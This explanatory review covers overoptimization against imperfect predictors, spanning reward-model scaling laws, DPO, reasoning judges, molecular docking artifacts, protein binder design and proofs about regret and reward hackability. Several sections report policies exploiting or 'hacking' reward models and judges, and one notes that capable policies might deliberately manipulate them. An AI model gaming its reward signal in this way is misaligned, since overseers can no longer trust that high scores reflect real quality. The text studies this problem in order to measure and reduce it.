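These limits apply when the verifier stays the same as sampling increases. Improving the verifier can raise them, and Stroebl and colleagues point to proof checkers as verifiers with no such limit. A proof checker accepts a formal mathematical proof only if every step is valid, so sampling more proofs never adds false positives. If a model writes a valid proof once in a million attempts, three million attempts have about a 95% chance of producing one, which the checker will accept.

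## Reward models: size, data and optimization pressure

Developers use a reward model's scores to choose or improve a language model's output when a proof checker can't assess what matters, such as whether a story is good or an answer is helpful. In 2022, Gao and colleagues varied the reward model and the amount of search against it. In their experiments, larger reward models and those trained on more data withstood more search. A theory from 2026 suggests that the data may have to grow about as fast as the number of answers searched.

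To train a reward model, developers show people two answers to the same prompt and record which one they prefer. The model gives each answer a score r, and the difference between the scores determines the predicted probability that people prefer the first answer:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r₁ − r₂))).

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a 2-point lead gives 88%. Training adjusts the scores to fit the recorded choices. Researchers then optimize a language model, which they call the *policy*.

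### A large model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization requires knowing the true value of the answers that the search selects, and paying people to judge them at every stage would cost too much. In place of people, Gao and colleagues used a *gold* reward model with 6 billion parameters, which OpenAI had trained on human preferences. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used 90,000 of the labels to train smaller *proxy* models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. The search used only the proxy's scores, but the researchers could compute the gold score of any answer.

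One prompt was a riddle about what is full of holes but still holds water. A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from ten answers (proxy score 0.23, gold score 0.48). From a hundred, it picked a description of a tornado (proxy score 0.90, gold score −0.34). From 30,000, it picked an answer about potholes (gold score 0.55).

The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, so it makes mistakes too. The design measures the proxy's error only against the gold model, so it doesn't capture how far the gold model departs from people's judgments.

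### The rise and fall of true value

Results for a single prompt are erratic, but averages over many prompts follow smooth curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimized policy and the original. Gao and colleagues found that the average gain in gold score was close to

d(a − b·d) for best-of-N, and

d(a − b·ln d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b are constants fitted to each reward model. At first the gain grows with d, but the term with b eventually outweighs it. Gao and colleagues think that b mostly reflects answers unlike those the reward model learned from.

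They chose the best-of-N formula using searches of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results of searches of up to 60,000. The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to d = 0, because its slope there is infinite.

For best-of-N, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where its slope, a − 2b·d, is zero. The gain there is a²/(4b), in standard deviations of the gold score. Suppose a is 1, and compare a reward model with b = 0.25 to a better one with b = 0.125.

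| KL divergence | Answers examined | Gain with b = 0.25 | Gain with b = 0.125 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 nat | 6 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
| 4 nats | 147 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| 9 nats | 22,000 | 0.75 | 1.88 |
| 16 nats | 24 million | 0 | 2.00 |
| 25 nats | 200 billion | −1.25 | 1.88 |

Halving b doubles the highest gain and moves the peak from 147 answers to 24 million. At 24 million answers, search against the worse reward model has lost everything it had gained. Even reducing b from 0.25 to 0.20 moves the peak to about ten times as many answers.

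For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(a/b − 1), so it moves even faster as b changes. If a is 1, halving b from 0.5 to 0.25 moves the peak from about 7 nats to about 400. These nats aren't comparable with those for best-of-N.

### Larger reward models and more data

With the policy and data fixed, b fell by roughly the same amount for each tenfold increase in the proxy's parameters. For reinforcement learning, a was nearly the same at every proxy size, so the fall in b alone accounted for the higher peaks.

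More data also helped, though the trend was less regular. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, reward models of every size were barely better than chance. Above that, they all improved with more data, and larger ones generally improved faster. Training on 8,000 different comparisons gave a clear improvement, but going through the same 2,000 four times made almost no difference.

There was also weak evidence that reward models with the same error on held-out comparisons withstand search equally well, whether their accuracy comes from model size or more training data. If that holds generally, developers could use an ordinary accuracy test to predict how much search a reward model can withstand.

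Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) repeated the design with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* and found the same general pattern. They used a gold model with 7 billion parameters and proxies with up to 1.3 billion, and in some tests they reversed a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between people. Scoring each answer by the lowest score from five proxies removed the decline in best-of-N searches of up to 12,500 answers. This improvement added to those from larger proxies and more data.

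Developers can also collect new comparisons during training and use them to update the reward model. Gao and colleagues calculated what would happen if they did this k times at equal intervals, assuming that a and b stayed the same and that the distances d added up. The gain from reinforcement learning would then be

d(a − b·ln d + b·ln k).

Setting the formula's slope to zero shows that k rounds multiply both the peak gain and the distance at which it occurs by k. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to fail when the rounds become too short. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a later analysis in which repeated retraining slowed overoptimization, but each round helped less than the one before.

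### A larger policy is not a longer search

Gao and colleagues optimized policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters against a proxy with 12 million. The larger policy started with better answers and gained less from optimization. Both policies' gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was nearly the same. A test with a 3-billion-parameter proxy gave similar results. If more capable optimizers exploited predictors faster, the larger policy should have peaked sooner.

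A larger policy writes better answers, but sampling ten answers from it involves the same amount of search as sampling ten from a smaller one. The result therefore counts against the claim that a more capable model automatically exploits its reward model faster. It doesn't show what happens if developers also give that model more search.

Gao and colleagues note that they tried only two policy sizes and may have missed a trend. They also warn that these policies were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and that the curves may not hold for policies that can. (*Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, a 2026 paper discussed below, adds that the policy-size result contradicted other internal findings at OpenAI. In the original, that caveat concerns a different result, that larger reward models needed about as many comparisons as smaller ones to rise above chance.)

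### Training without a separate reward model

*Direct preference optimization* (DPO) trains the policy directly on the comparisons. For each pair, it raises the ratio of the preferred answer's probability to the rejected answer's, relative to that ratio under the original model. The policy then contains an implicit reward model, which scores an answer by how much more probable training has made it.

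In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested whether training without a separate reward model prevents overoptimization. They trained policies with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two similar methods. They used GPT-4 to judge how often each policy's summaries beat human-written ones.

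The win rate rose and then fell as the policies moved farther from the original. With a weak penalty on KL divergence, the best results often came after only a quarter of a pass through the data. The 2022 reinforcement learning formula fitted the win rates well, but a simple quadratic in d fitted them about as well.

The smallest policy began to decline almost immediately, while the largest barely declined with one of the methods. In DPO the same network is both the predictor and the policy, so making it larger improves both. The net effect in these tests was less overoptimization.

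Rafailov and colleagues trace part of the problem to answers that appear in no comparison. Suppose there are three possible answers, and the data contain one comparison that favours the first over the second and one that favours the reverse. DPO fits these data equally well whether the policy gives the first two answers 50% probability each, or gives them 5% each and the third answer 90%. The training objective therefore doesn't rule out a policy that strongly favours the third answer, even though no data support it.

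Among policies of the same size, the win rate had no clear relationship with how accurately the implicit reward model ranked pairs of answers.

### Judges that reason before they answer

Many newer reward models are *generative*: a language model reads two answers and writes a verdict. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) compared judges that give only a verdict with judges that write out their reasoning first. The judges had 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, and the story-writing policies trained on their verdicts had 0.6 to 8 billion. During training, a policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge picked one, and DPO updated the policy. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories.

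On pairs of human-written stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But in seven of eight matched tests, policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak gold-model rating. The average lead was 126 Elo points, which on the usual scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. Among the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judges, one with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version with 82.3%.

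These results suggest that a more accurate judge can be easier to exploit, but the evidence is limited. Raychev and colleagues also trained the two types of judge differently. The gold model was a verdict-only judge from the same family, so it may have shared the preferences of the other verdict-only judges. A different large model compared the best stories from two of the tests and chose those from verdict-only training in 42 of 80 cases, close to an even split. In one of the tests, 94% of the stories from verdict-only training began with the same line.

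Increasing the judge's size helped more consistently. For a 4-billion-parameter policy, the best judge was the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge. Reasoning judges also improved with size, though the 8-billion-parameter judge did slightly better than the 14-billion-parameter one.

The effect of policy size depended on the judge. With a 4-billion-parameter verdict-only judge, larger policies reached higher ratings. With a reasoning judge of the same size, the largest policy reached the highest peak but also declined first:

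| Policy size | When the gold rating peaked |
|---|---|
| 0.6 and 1.7 billion | near the end of about 460 training steps |
| 4 billion | around step 320 |
| 8 billion | around step 130 |

This differs from the 2022 result, in which policy size had little effect on when the peak occurred. Gao and colleagues measured search by KL divergence, whereas these peaks are measured in training steps. A large policy might therefore move farther in each step without being more prone to exploit the reward model at a given KL divergence, although the larger policy in the 2022 study moved less per step.

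Other recent results are also mixed. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) finds that policies exploited weaker judges sooner than stronger ones from the same family, but that a larger policy exploited judges sooner only in some settings. In *Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025), researchers deliberately rewarded models for using the word "absolutely". Models that reasoned before answering learned to do this sooner than those that didn't, though both ended up using the word almost every time.

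### How much data a given search can use

Gao and colleagues had no simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one that combines data and search. If M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence in nats, the best achievable gain in true value grows roughly as

√min(ln M, K).

The smaller of ln M and K sets the limit. More search doesn't help if there are too few comparisons, nor do more comparisons if the policy can't move far enough to use them.

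In their model, every answer has a true value drawn independently from one Gaussian with standard deviation σ. For each prompt, a random fraction p of the answers is suitable. The developer chooses M pairs of answers to compare before learning anything about their values, and the original policy picks answers without regard to value.

The limit from K comes from how far a change in probabilities can move a Gaussian average. For any positive number t, a standard inequality for KL divergence shows that the gain is at most K/t + tσ²/2. This bound is lowest when t = √(2K)/σ, which gives

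gain ≤ σ√(2K).

The limit from M comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and on average at most 2pM of these suit a given prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so picking one of those gives only the average value. The policy can therefore do no better than pick the best of about 2pM Gaussian draws, which gives

gain ≤ σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

To show that a policy can come close to these limits, Aouad and colleagues take about √(2M) answers and compare every pair once, which uses at most M comparisons and ranks all the answers. For each prompt, the policy draws about e^K of the suitable answers at random and picks the highest-ranked one, or ranks all of them if there are fewer. This takes at most K nats. For large M and K, the gain is about

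σ√(2 min(K, ln(p√(2M)))).

This is smaller than the upper limit by a factor of at most about √2, because the logarithm of √M is half that of M. The same growth holds when people's choices are noisy. In that case, each answer is compared many times, and the share of comparisons it wins gives a good estimate of its rank.

### A thousand times more data

Under the upper limit, multiplying the comparisons by 1,000 lets the developer usefully optimize for another ln 1,000, or about 6.9, nats of KL divergence. For best-of-N, the KL divergence is about ln N − 1, so another 6.9 nats means sampling about 1,000 times as many answers, and the data would have to grow in proportion to the number of answers sampled.

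| Compared answers that suit a prompt | Useful search | Best-of-N answers | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 6.9 nats | 2,700 | 3.7σ |
| 1 million | 13.8 nats | 2.7 million | 5.3σ |

A thousandfold increase in both data and search raises the largest possible gain by only about 41%.

Reward models may need more data than the table suggests. With the strategy that Aouad and colleagues proved would work, 1,000 times more comparisons support only 3.5 more nats, or about 32 times as many answers, so the number of comparisons has to grow with the square of the number of answers. Their proofs don't establish where the true requirement lies between this rate and the table's.

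Drawing more answers takes only computing power, while human comparisons take people's time, so if this law holds in practice, search could easily outgrow the data. But the law doesn't predict that true value would then fall. Their theoretical reward model scores each answer by its expected true value given the comparisons, so further search neither raises nor lowers true value. The decline that Gao and colleagues measured requires a reward model that overrates unfamiliar answers.

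### Testing the law

Aouad and colleagues tested the effect of the amount of training data using a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each proxy, they drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest average gold score that best-of-N reached at any N up to 8,192.

For the smallest proxy, a curve based on √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in this peak, compared with 99.0% for ln M, 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The √(ln M) curve also fitted well for the larger proxies, with noisy labels and with another optimization method. So the benefit of data clearly grows very slowly, but the exact formula is less certain, because √(ln M) and ln M have almost the same shape over this range. With noisy labels, ln M fitted slightly better for the smallest proxy, while the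 tests without noise favoured √(ln M) for the larger proxies.

The fits describe the height of the peak but not the number of answers at which it occurs, so they don't directly test the prediction that data must grow in proportion to search.

The experiment also differs from the theory in how information spreads between answers. In the theory, learning that one answer is good reveals nothing about answers outside the comparisons. The only form of generalization is that the same answer may suit several prompts, which p represents. But the experiment compared each answer with only one other. Under the theory's assumptions, such data identify only the better answer in each pair, so the gain could never exceed 0.56σ, however many pairs there were. The proxies were also choosing among new answers to new prompts, so they must have learned general features of good answers. The theory therefore can't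 fully explain why the formula fits.

Generalization could greatly reduce the data required. Suppose an answer's value were a weighted sum of 100 measurable features. Once the developer had enough comparisons to estimate the 100 weights accurately, the reward model could rank billions of new answers without more data. Real reward models fall between this case and one in which every answer must be judged separately, and they may generalize worse as search moves away from answers like those in their training data.

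The theory also applies only when the developer chooses all the comparisons in advance. Developers who collect new comparisons during training can ask people about the answers the search is finding, so each comparison may help more than the law predicts.

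## Molecule and protein design with ever larger searches

Experiments on reward models usually rely on another model to judge the chosen answers, but in molecule and protein design, a laboratory can test the candidates directly. Researchers score a huge number of candidates by computer, then make and test some of the promising ones. The collections of molecules that drug researchers search have recently grown about 10,000-fold. This growth has mostly improved laboratory results, even though the highest scores now often belong to molecules that don't work.

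### How docking works

Many drugs work by attaching to a protein. *Docking* programs estimate how well a molecule fits into a pocket on the protein's surface. A program tries the molecule in up to hundreds of thousands of positions and shapes, estimates the energy of each, and keeps the best score, so every molecule's score is already the result of a small search.

Docking scores come mostly from physics formulas rather than learned models. These formulas cover effects such as electrical attraction and the energy needed to pull a molecule out of water. Docking can therefore show what happens when searches grow but the predictor stays fixed and imperfect, but not whether learned predictors improve fast enough to keep up with stronger search.

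Researchers have used machine learning in docking mainly to save computation. *Rapid traversal of vast chemical space using machine learning-guided docking screens* describes classifiers trained on a million docked molecules to predict which others would score well. These classifiers imitate the docking score, so they can't correct its mistakes.

### More artifacts and more hits from the same score

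In docking searches against three receptors, the scores of the top 5,000 molecules improved roughly with the logarithm of library size, up to more than a billion molecules. The best score improved faster, because the top molecule was increasingly often an *artifact*, a molecule that scores well because of a flaw in the scoring.

Among 1.3 billion molecules docked against the sigma-2 receptor, over 98% of the top 100 were artifacts of one kind, in which the computer model had put a hydrogen atom in the wrong place. Against a dopamine receptor, the main artifacts were molecules bent into shapes that would take too much energy to hold. Artifacts are too rare to show up in the small tests that researchers run before a large search, and they differ from one protein to the next. They almost disappear among molecules ranked below the top 100,000.

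A larger search using the same score can find both more artifacts and more working molecules. Suppose a laboratory can test 100 molecules, and in every million candidates, ten score well and bind to the protein, while one is an artifact that scores even better.

| Library size | Binders | Artifacts | Binders among the top 100 | Binders among the next 100 after skipping the top one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
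| 1 million | 10 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 10 million | 100 | 10 | 90 | 100 |
| 100 million | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 1 billion | 10,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 100 |

The numbers of binders and artifacts grow at the same rate, but the top 100 become a smaller fraction of the library as it grows, so testing only those is a stricter selection. Their true value rises and then collapses, as it did with the rare traps among the robot's plans, even though the score is equally accurate in every row. Chemists can prevent the collapse by choosing from slightly lower ranks.

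Researchers don't know the artifact rate in advance, so one strategy is to spread tests over several ranges of rank, from the top 100 to the top million. With 20 tests in each of five ranges, the billion-molecule search in the example would find about 20 binders instead of none. In simulations of large libraries, this strategy cut the share of artifacts among tested molecules from 100% to between 25% and 50%.

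### Laboratory results

The best evidence comes from AmpC β-lactamase, an enzyme that helps bacteria resist antibiotics. *The impact of library size and scale of testing on virtual screening* (2025) compares a search of 99 million molecules followed by 44 laboratory tests with a search of 1.7 billion molecules followed by 1,521 tests. The *hit rate*, the share of tested molecules that work, doubled with the larger library, and the hits were more potent.

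Mailhot, Holland and colleagues (2026), in *Chemical Distance-Based Acceleration of Large Library Docking with ChemSTEP*, extended the comparison to 13.2 billion molecules and tested 241. They report hit rates of 2%, 25% and 37% for the three libraries, from smallest to largest. The rise from 2% to 25% is much more than a doubling, probably because the two papers define a hit differently. The 2% represents a single hit among 44 molecules tested. If every molecule with an inhibition constant of up to 400 micromolar counts as a hit (lower values mean greater potency), the smallest library produced 5 hits in 44 tests, or 11%, and the largest produced 106 in 241, or 44%.

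Small test sets give unreliable hit rates. When the researchers drew smaller samples from the 1,521 tested molecules, the hit rate stabilized only once a sample contained several hundred molecules.

In a more even comparison, Mailhot and colleagues took 187 tested molecules from each of the two larger libraries. The 13.2-billion library gave 27 inhibitors stronger than 13 micromolar, the strongest at 220 nanomolar. The 1.7-billion library gave 11, the strongest at 860 nanomolar. The difference in the number of inhibitors is unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller library had also produced a 460-nanomolar inhibitor, but that molecule ranked only 391st by docking score among the molecules tested.

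Mailhot and colleagues docked only negatively charged molecules, because AmpC binds almost nothing else. In earlier searches, the hit rate had peaked at around the top one in 100,000, and artifacts had begun to appear above the top one in a million. They therefore considered every molecule in about the top one in 250,000, a total of 50,165, rather than only the highest scorers. They then removed molecules with poorly matched hydrogen bonds, grouped similar ones, excluded those too close to known inhibitors, and inspected the rest by eye. They ordered 303, and the supplier managed to make 241.

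A cut-off of one in 250,000 by score is equally strict at any library size, but about eight times as many molecules passed it in the larger library. That left more candidates for the later filters and the chemists, which may account for part of the gain.

Searching less thoroughly also did not worsen the results. The ChemSTEP method docks a random sample, then repeatedly docks molecules that resemble the high scorers found so far. It found 92% of the library's high scorers after docking 0.5% of the molecules. In 100 repeated runs, stopping earlier preserved the overall hit rate and raised the hit rate for the more potent inhibitors. Mailhot and colleagues suggest that high scorers with many high-scoring relatives are more promising, though they have tested this on only one enzyme.

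AmpC is also an unusually favourable target, because chemists know what kind of molecule binds to it. Outside one large family of receptors, experts who pick molecules by hand typically get a hit rate of about 12%, and rates are usually lower without hand-picking. Even these figures may be too high, because researchers have less reason to publish a search that found nothing.

Results for the cannabinoid receptor CB2 are less clear. *Library docking for Cannabinoid-2 Receptor ligands* (Rachman, Iliopoulos-Tsoutsouvas and colleagues, 2026) reports 6 hits in 34 tests after docking 7 million molecules, and 49 in 290 after docking 2.6 billion. Both hit rates are about 17%, although the abstract reports an improvement. The larger library did better among high-scoring molecules, and its best hit was over 14 times more potent than the smaller library's. But testing eight times as many molecules gives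 more chances of finding an exceptional one, and the two searches used different structures of the receptor.

Rachman and colleagues also docked 1.6 billion molecules against the same structure they used in the 7-million-molecule search, but tried only a quarter as many positions and shapes for each. That search produced at least 16 hits in 151 tests, or 11%. A larger library may therefore help little if the program samples each molecule less thoroughly.

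### Checking the winners with another score

A molecule that scores well because of errors in one scoring formula may not score well under another. According to the drug-discovery blog Practical Fragments (2024), researchers therefore rechecked the top hits from the 1.7-billion-molecule AmpC search with a different method, FACTS.

*Identifying Artifacts from Large Library Docking* (2024) reports a laboratory test of such checks. The researchers made 128 high-ranking molecules, 39 that the checks had flagged as likely artifacts and 89 that looked plausible. None of the flagged molecules detectably inhibited AmpC, while 57% of the plausible ones did, for an overall hit rate of about 40%. The researchers chose how many flagged molecules to include, so the test doesn't show how common artifacts were among the top-ranked molecules.

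This method doesn't require either score to become more accurate. If each score badly overrates one molecule in a million, and their errors are independent, both will badly overrate only one in a trillion. Mailhot and colleagues note that chemists can already choose from more than 4 trillion made-to-order molecules, so both scores would still badly overrate about four of them. If the two scores share a mistake, there could be far more.

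### Proteins designed against a structure predictor

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds. Even a chain of 50 has about 10⁶⁵ possible sequences, so designers can't score them all. Many want a *binder*, a new protein that attaches to a chosen target. Earlier methods for designing binders were largely based on Rosetta, software that estimates energies with physics-based formulas. *Design Trade-Offs between Target Binding and Self-Association* reports that the laboratory success rates of these methods were generally below 1% or below 0.01%, depending on the target.

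*Improving de novo protein binder design with deep learning* tested such designs with AlphaFold2 and RoseTTAFold, neural networks that predict a protein's shape from its sequence. The researchers used them to estimate whether each design would fold and attach to its target as intended. Selecting designs with these networks, which hadn't guided the original search, raised the success rate nearly tenfold.

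Designers can also search against the structure predictor itself. BindCraft, as described in *Ovo, an open-source ecosystem for de novo protein design*, works in three steps:

1. It starts from a random sequence and uses a version of AlphaFold2 trained on groups of proteins to predict how the binder and target fit together. It then follows the gradient to change the sequence, raising the network's confidence and the number of contacts between the two proteins.
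2. ProteinMPNN or a related network, which proposes sequences likely to fold into a given shape, replaces the amino acids that don't touch the target.
3. A version of AlphaFold2 that has never seen groups of proteins predicts the result again. BindCraft discards designs with low confidence, or whose predicted position has moved too far from the original.

The redesign in the second step makes the protein easier to produce and more soluble. High confidence from AlphaFold2 evidently doesn't guarantee either. The confidence score concerns the protein's shape, so even a perfect shape predictor could favour a protein that won't dissolve, and prediction error is therefore not the only cause.

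*Tools For Building Artificial Biological Nanostructures* cites laboratory success rates of 10% to 100% for BindCraft, depending on the target. These are the developers' own figures and cover only designs that had passed all the filters.

Some published success rates come only from computational tests, without laboratory experiments. *AlphaDesign*, another method that designs proteins using AlphaFold, reports that 39.1% of its 50-amino-acid binders passed standard computational tests, and 6% passed with stricter limits on the predicted errors. These tests also relied on AlphaFold's predictions, so they may miss errors that the design process exploited.

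BindCraft's results can't show how much of the progress came from a more accurate predictor, because it differed from the Rosetta methods in its predictor, search and checks all at once. A tenfold gain from better checks would raise the older success rates only to around 0.1% to 10%, so other changes probably helped too, although the methods were tested on different targets.

Restricting the search may be one of those changes. *Protein engineering* describes a common method in which the network RFdiffusion generates protein shapes around the target, ProteinMPNN proposes sequences for them, and a structure predictor checks the results. The predictor selects from designs that are plausible according to the other networks, instead of steering the search towards whatever it rates highest. BindCraft uses the predictor to steer the search, but then replaces part of the sequence and checks the design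 again. That check is only partly independent, because the versions of AlphaFold2 used for steering and checking may share mistakes.

### Designing from a fixed dataset

In *offline model-based optimization*, designers have a set of past measurements and can't make new ones until the search is over. The simplest method trains a surrogate on the measurements, then changes a design by gradient steps to raise its predicted value.

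Suppose a design has one adjustable setting, x, and the design's true value is 10x − x². The best setting is 5, where the value is 25. The dataset covers settings from 0 to 4 evenly, and the surrogate fits a straight line to it. Within that range, the surrogate is off by at most 2.7.

| Setting | Predicted value | True value |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 26.7 | 24 |
| 5 | 32.7 | 25 |
| 8 | 50.7 | 16 |
| 10 | 62.7 | 0 |

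The line always slopes upwards, so gradient steps never stop. A surrogate that could fit a curve would put the peak in the right place, so further search would do no harm. Keeping the straight line but stopping at the edge of the data would give 24 of the possible 25 points.

*Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization* (2021) trains the surrogate to predict lower values for designs it may overrate. It finds these designs during training by running gradient ascent from designs in the dataset. This resembles adversarial training for image classifiers, except that nobody measures the true value of the new designs, so the surrogate may learn to underrate some good ones.

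In *Generative Adversarial Model-Based Optimization via Source Critic Regularization*, Yao, Gardner and colleagues (2024) instead restrict the search to regions where the surrogate is reliable, and adjust the strength of this restriction as the search proceeds. Combined with a standard optimizer, their method outperformed existing methods on a set of design tasks.

Unrestricted gradient ascent doesn't always fail, however. *Regulatory DNA sequence Design with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) tested it on stretches of DNA that control how active a gene is. The researchers optimized sequences against a surrogate and scored them with a separate model, which stood in for laboratory measurements. The surrogate's predictions kept rising and a gap opened between the two models' scores, but the designs still scored reasonably well on the separate model, even when the surrogate was trained on only part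 of the data. As with gold reward models, this result depends on how accurate the separate model is.

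## What has been proved about accurate models and free optimizers

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover every possible optimizer. A limit on a predictor's largest error also limits regret, the gap between the best available option and the one the optimizer picks, however hard the optimizer searches. A limit on the predictor's average error gives much less protection. Researchers have also proved that almost every imperfect world model ranks some pair of policies in the wrong order, though the difference between the two policies may be tiny.

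### Average error and largest error

Suppose a robot's planner has a million plans to choose from, the best of them worth 90 points. Its predictor is exactly right about all of them except one, a worthless plan that it rates at 100. The predictor's average error is 0.0001 points. A planner that examines 1,000 random plans has a one-in-1,000 chance of coming across the worthless plan. A planner that examines all million always picks it and gets 0 points instead of 90.

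A limit on the largest error also limits how much an optimizer can lose by exploiting errors. If no estimate is off by more than e, the best plan's estimate is at most e too low. The optimizer chooses the plan with the highest estimate, so that estimate is at least as high as the best plan's, and it is at most e too high. The chosen plan is therefore worth at most 2e less than the best one. If the largest error is 3 points, this gap, called regret, can't exceed 6 points, whether the optimizer examines ten plans or a trillion.

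This result supports the view that better predictors solve the problem, but developers can rarely measure the largest error. If they test 10,000 random plans and find no large errors, they can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3 plans in 10,000 have one. A pool of a million plans could still contain about 300 with large errors.

A low enough average error limits regret, because regret can't exceed the sum of the errors on the best plan and the chosen plan. Suppose developers measure an average error of ε on randomly drawn plans, and every plan has a probability of at least p of being drawn. Then that sum, and therefore regret, is at most ε/p. In the example, p is one in a million and ε is 0.0001, which gives a limit of 100 points, close to the actual loss of 90. Guaranteeing a regret below 1 point would require an average error below a millionth of a point. If some plans can be arbitrarily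 rare in the test data, no average error above zero is low enough to guarantee this.

### Answers a language model rarely gives

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) studied the same problem for reward models that choose among a language model's answers. They measured a reward model's typical error, ε, as the square root of its average squared error on the answers the language model normally gives. They also compared the language model with a better policy, using a number, C, that is higher when the language model gives the better policy's answers less often. If the better policy always gives one particular answer, and the language model gives it once in 100 samples, C is 100.

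They proved that no method of choosing can guarantee a regret, relative to the better policy, below

¼ × ε × √C.

If ε is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1 and C is 100, this limit is 0.25. If the good answer comes up once in 400 samples, the limit is 0.5. Halving the typical error therefore makes up for good answers being four times rarer. The limit describes the worst case for a given average error, so a particular reward model may do much better.

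Best-of-N can do worse than this limit, and Huang and colleagues proved that its true value can fall once N passes a certain size. They designed a method that randomly accepts or rejects sampled answers, with a penalty for making any answer much more likely than it was originally. They proved that this method comes as close to the limit as any method can, up to a constant factor, and that more sampling doesn't make it worse. In tests on school mathematics problems, accuracy with best-of-N rose and then fell with more sampling, while accuracy with the new method didn't fall. Both methods used the same reward model, so changing the optimizer removed the decline without making the predictor more accurate.

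*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) describes a similar advantage of caution in learning a policy from recorded data. The guarantee for a rule that picks the policy with the highest predicted reward depends on how well the data cover every policy the rule might pick. The guarantee for a *pessimistic* rule, which allows for the uncertainty in each estimate, depends only on how well the data cover the best policy. But the pessimistic rule needs an upper limit on how badly the reward model can fit the true reward, and a limit that is certain to hold may be too loose to be useful.

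### Errors over a sequence of actions

A world model's errors can build up because it has to predict many steps in a row. In 2002, Michael Kearns and Satinder Singh introduced the *simulation lemma*, which bounds the resulting error in a policy's predicted value. Lobel and Parr made this bound as tight as possible in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (2024).

Suppose each step earns a reward between 0 and 1, and each later step counts slightly less than the one before. If each step counts 90% as much as the previous one, the largest possible total is 10. This total, h, is called the *effective horizon*, because it is roughly how many steps ahead the planner cares about. Let δ be the largest share of probability that the world model assigns to the wrong next states, over all states and actions. If the model has the rewards themselves right, its error for any policy is at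 most

h − h / (1 + (h − 1)δ).

At each step, the model and reality agree on at least 1 − δ of the probability, so their distributions at step t overlap by at least (1 − δ)^t. In the worst case, everything outside that overlap earns the full reward in either the model or reality and nothing in the other. Adding up the discounted reward within the overlap gives the second term of the formula. The older version of the lemma added a new error of up to δ at every step, even after the errors summed to more than the total probability of 1. With δ at 0.01 and a horizon of 1,000, it allowed an error of 9,990, although the total reward can't exceed 1,000.

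| Effective horizon (largest possible total) | Largest error, δ = 0.01 | Largest error, δ = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.83 | 0.009 |
| 100 | 49.7 | 0.98 |
| 1,000 | 909 | 90.8 |

By the same argument as before, a planner that picks the best policy according to the model has regret of at most twice the error in the table. With a horizon of 100 and δ at 0.01, regret could be as high as 99.5 out of 100, so the guarantee rules out almost nothing. With δ at 0.0001, regret is below 2. The search budget doesn't appear in the formula, so the guarantee holds even for a planner that examines every policy.

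These are worst cases, and real errors may partly cancel out. Alrasheed and colleagues found that looking farther ahead improved a robot's success rate even with a learned model.

### Rewards that never reverse a ranking

Error bounds limit how far estimates can be off, but a planner's choice depends only on how it ranks the options. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when a proxy reward is certain never to reverse the true reward's ranking of two policies. They call the two rewards *hackable* if the proxy reverses the ranking of at least one pair of policies, and *unhackable* otherwise.

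One example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is truly worth 1 point. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it scores cleaning the attic higher than cleaning the other two rooms. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, as long as the robot either cleans a room or doesn't.

This changes if the robot can act at random. Suppose one policy always cleans only the attic, and another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom 90% of the time. The first policy scores higher on the proxy (1 against 0.9) but has a lower true value (1 against 1.9).

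Skalse and colleagues proved that this happens in general, for any set of policies that includes some policy together with every slight change to its action probabilities. On such a set, if two rewards never rank a pair of policies in opposite orders, either they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. A policy's expected reward is a sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the rewards. If two rewards weight these counts in genuinely different ways, some small change to the policy raises one sum and lowers the other. The theorem still applies if the set contains only nearly optimal policies, or only policies that rarely act at random.

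If the set of policies is finite, a useful unhackable proxy exists. Suppose no two policies have the same true value, and gradually change the true reward into its opposite. Some pair of policies must tie before any pair reverses order. The reward at that moment is a proxy that gives those two policies equal value but never ranks a worse policy above a better one. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a condition missing from the original theorem: the policies' action counts must not all lie on a single line. If they do, every pair ties at the same moment, and the proxy gives all policies the same value.

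Skalse and colleagues call their definition "arguably too strict" because it counts a reversed pair even if no optimizer would find either policy. They point out that a dishwashing robot is very unlikely to stumble on a way to solve climate change, so ignoring that option in its reward does little harm. They also note that a hackable reward won't necessarily be hacked.

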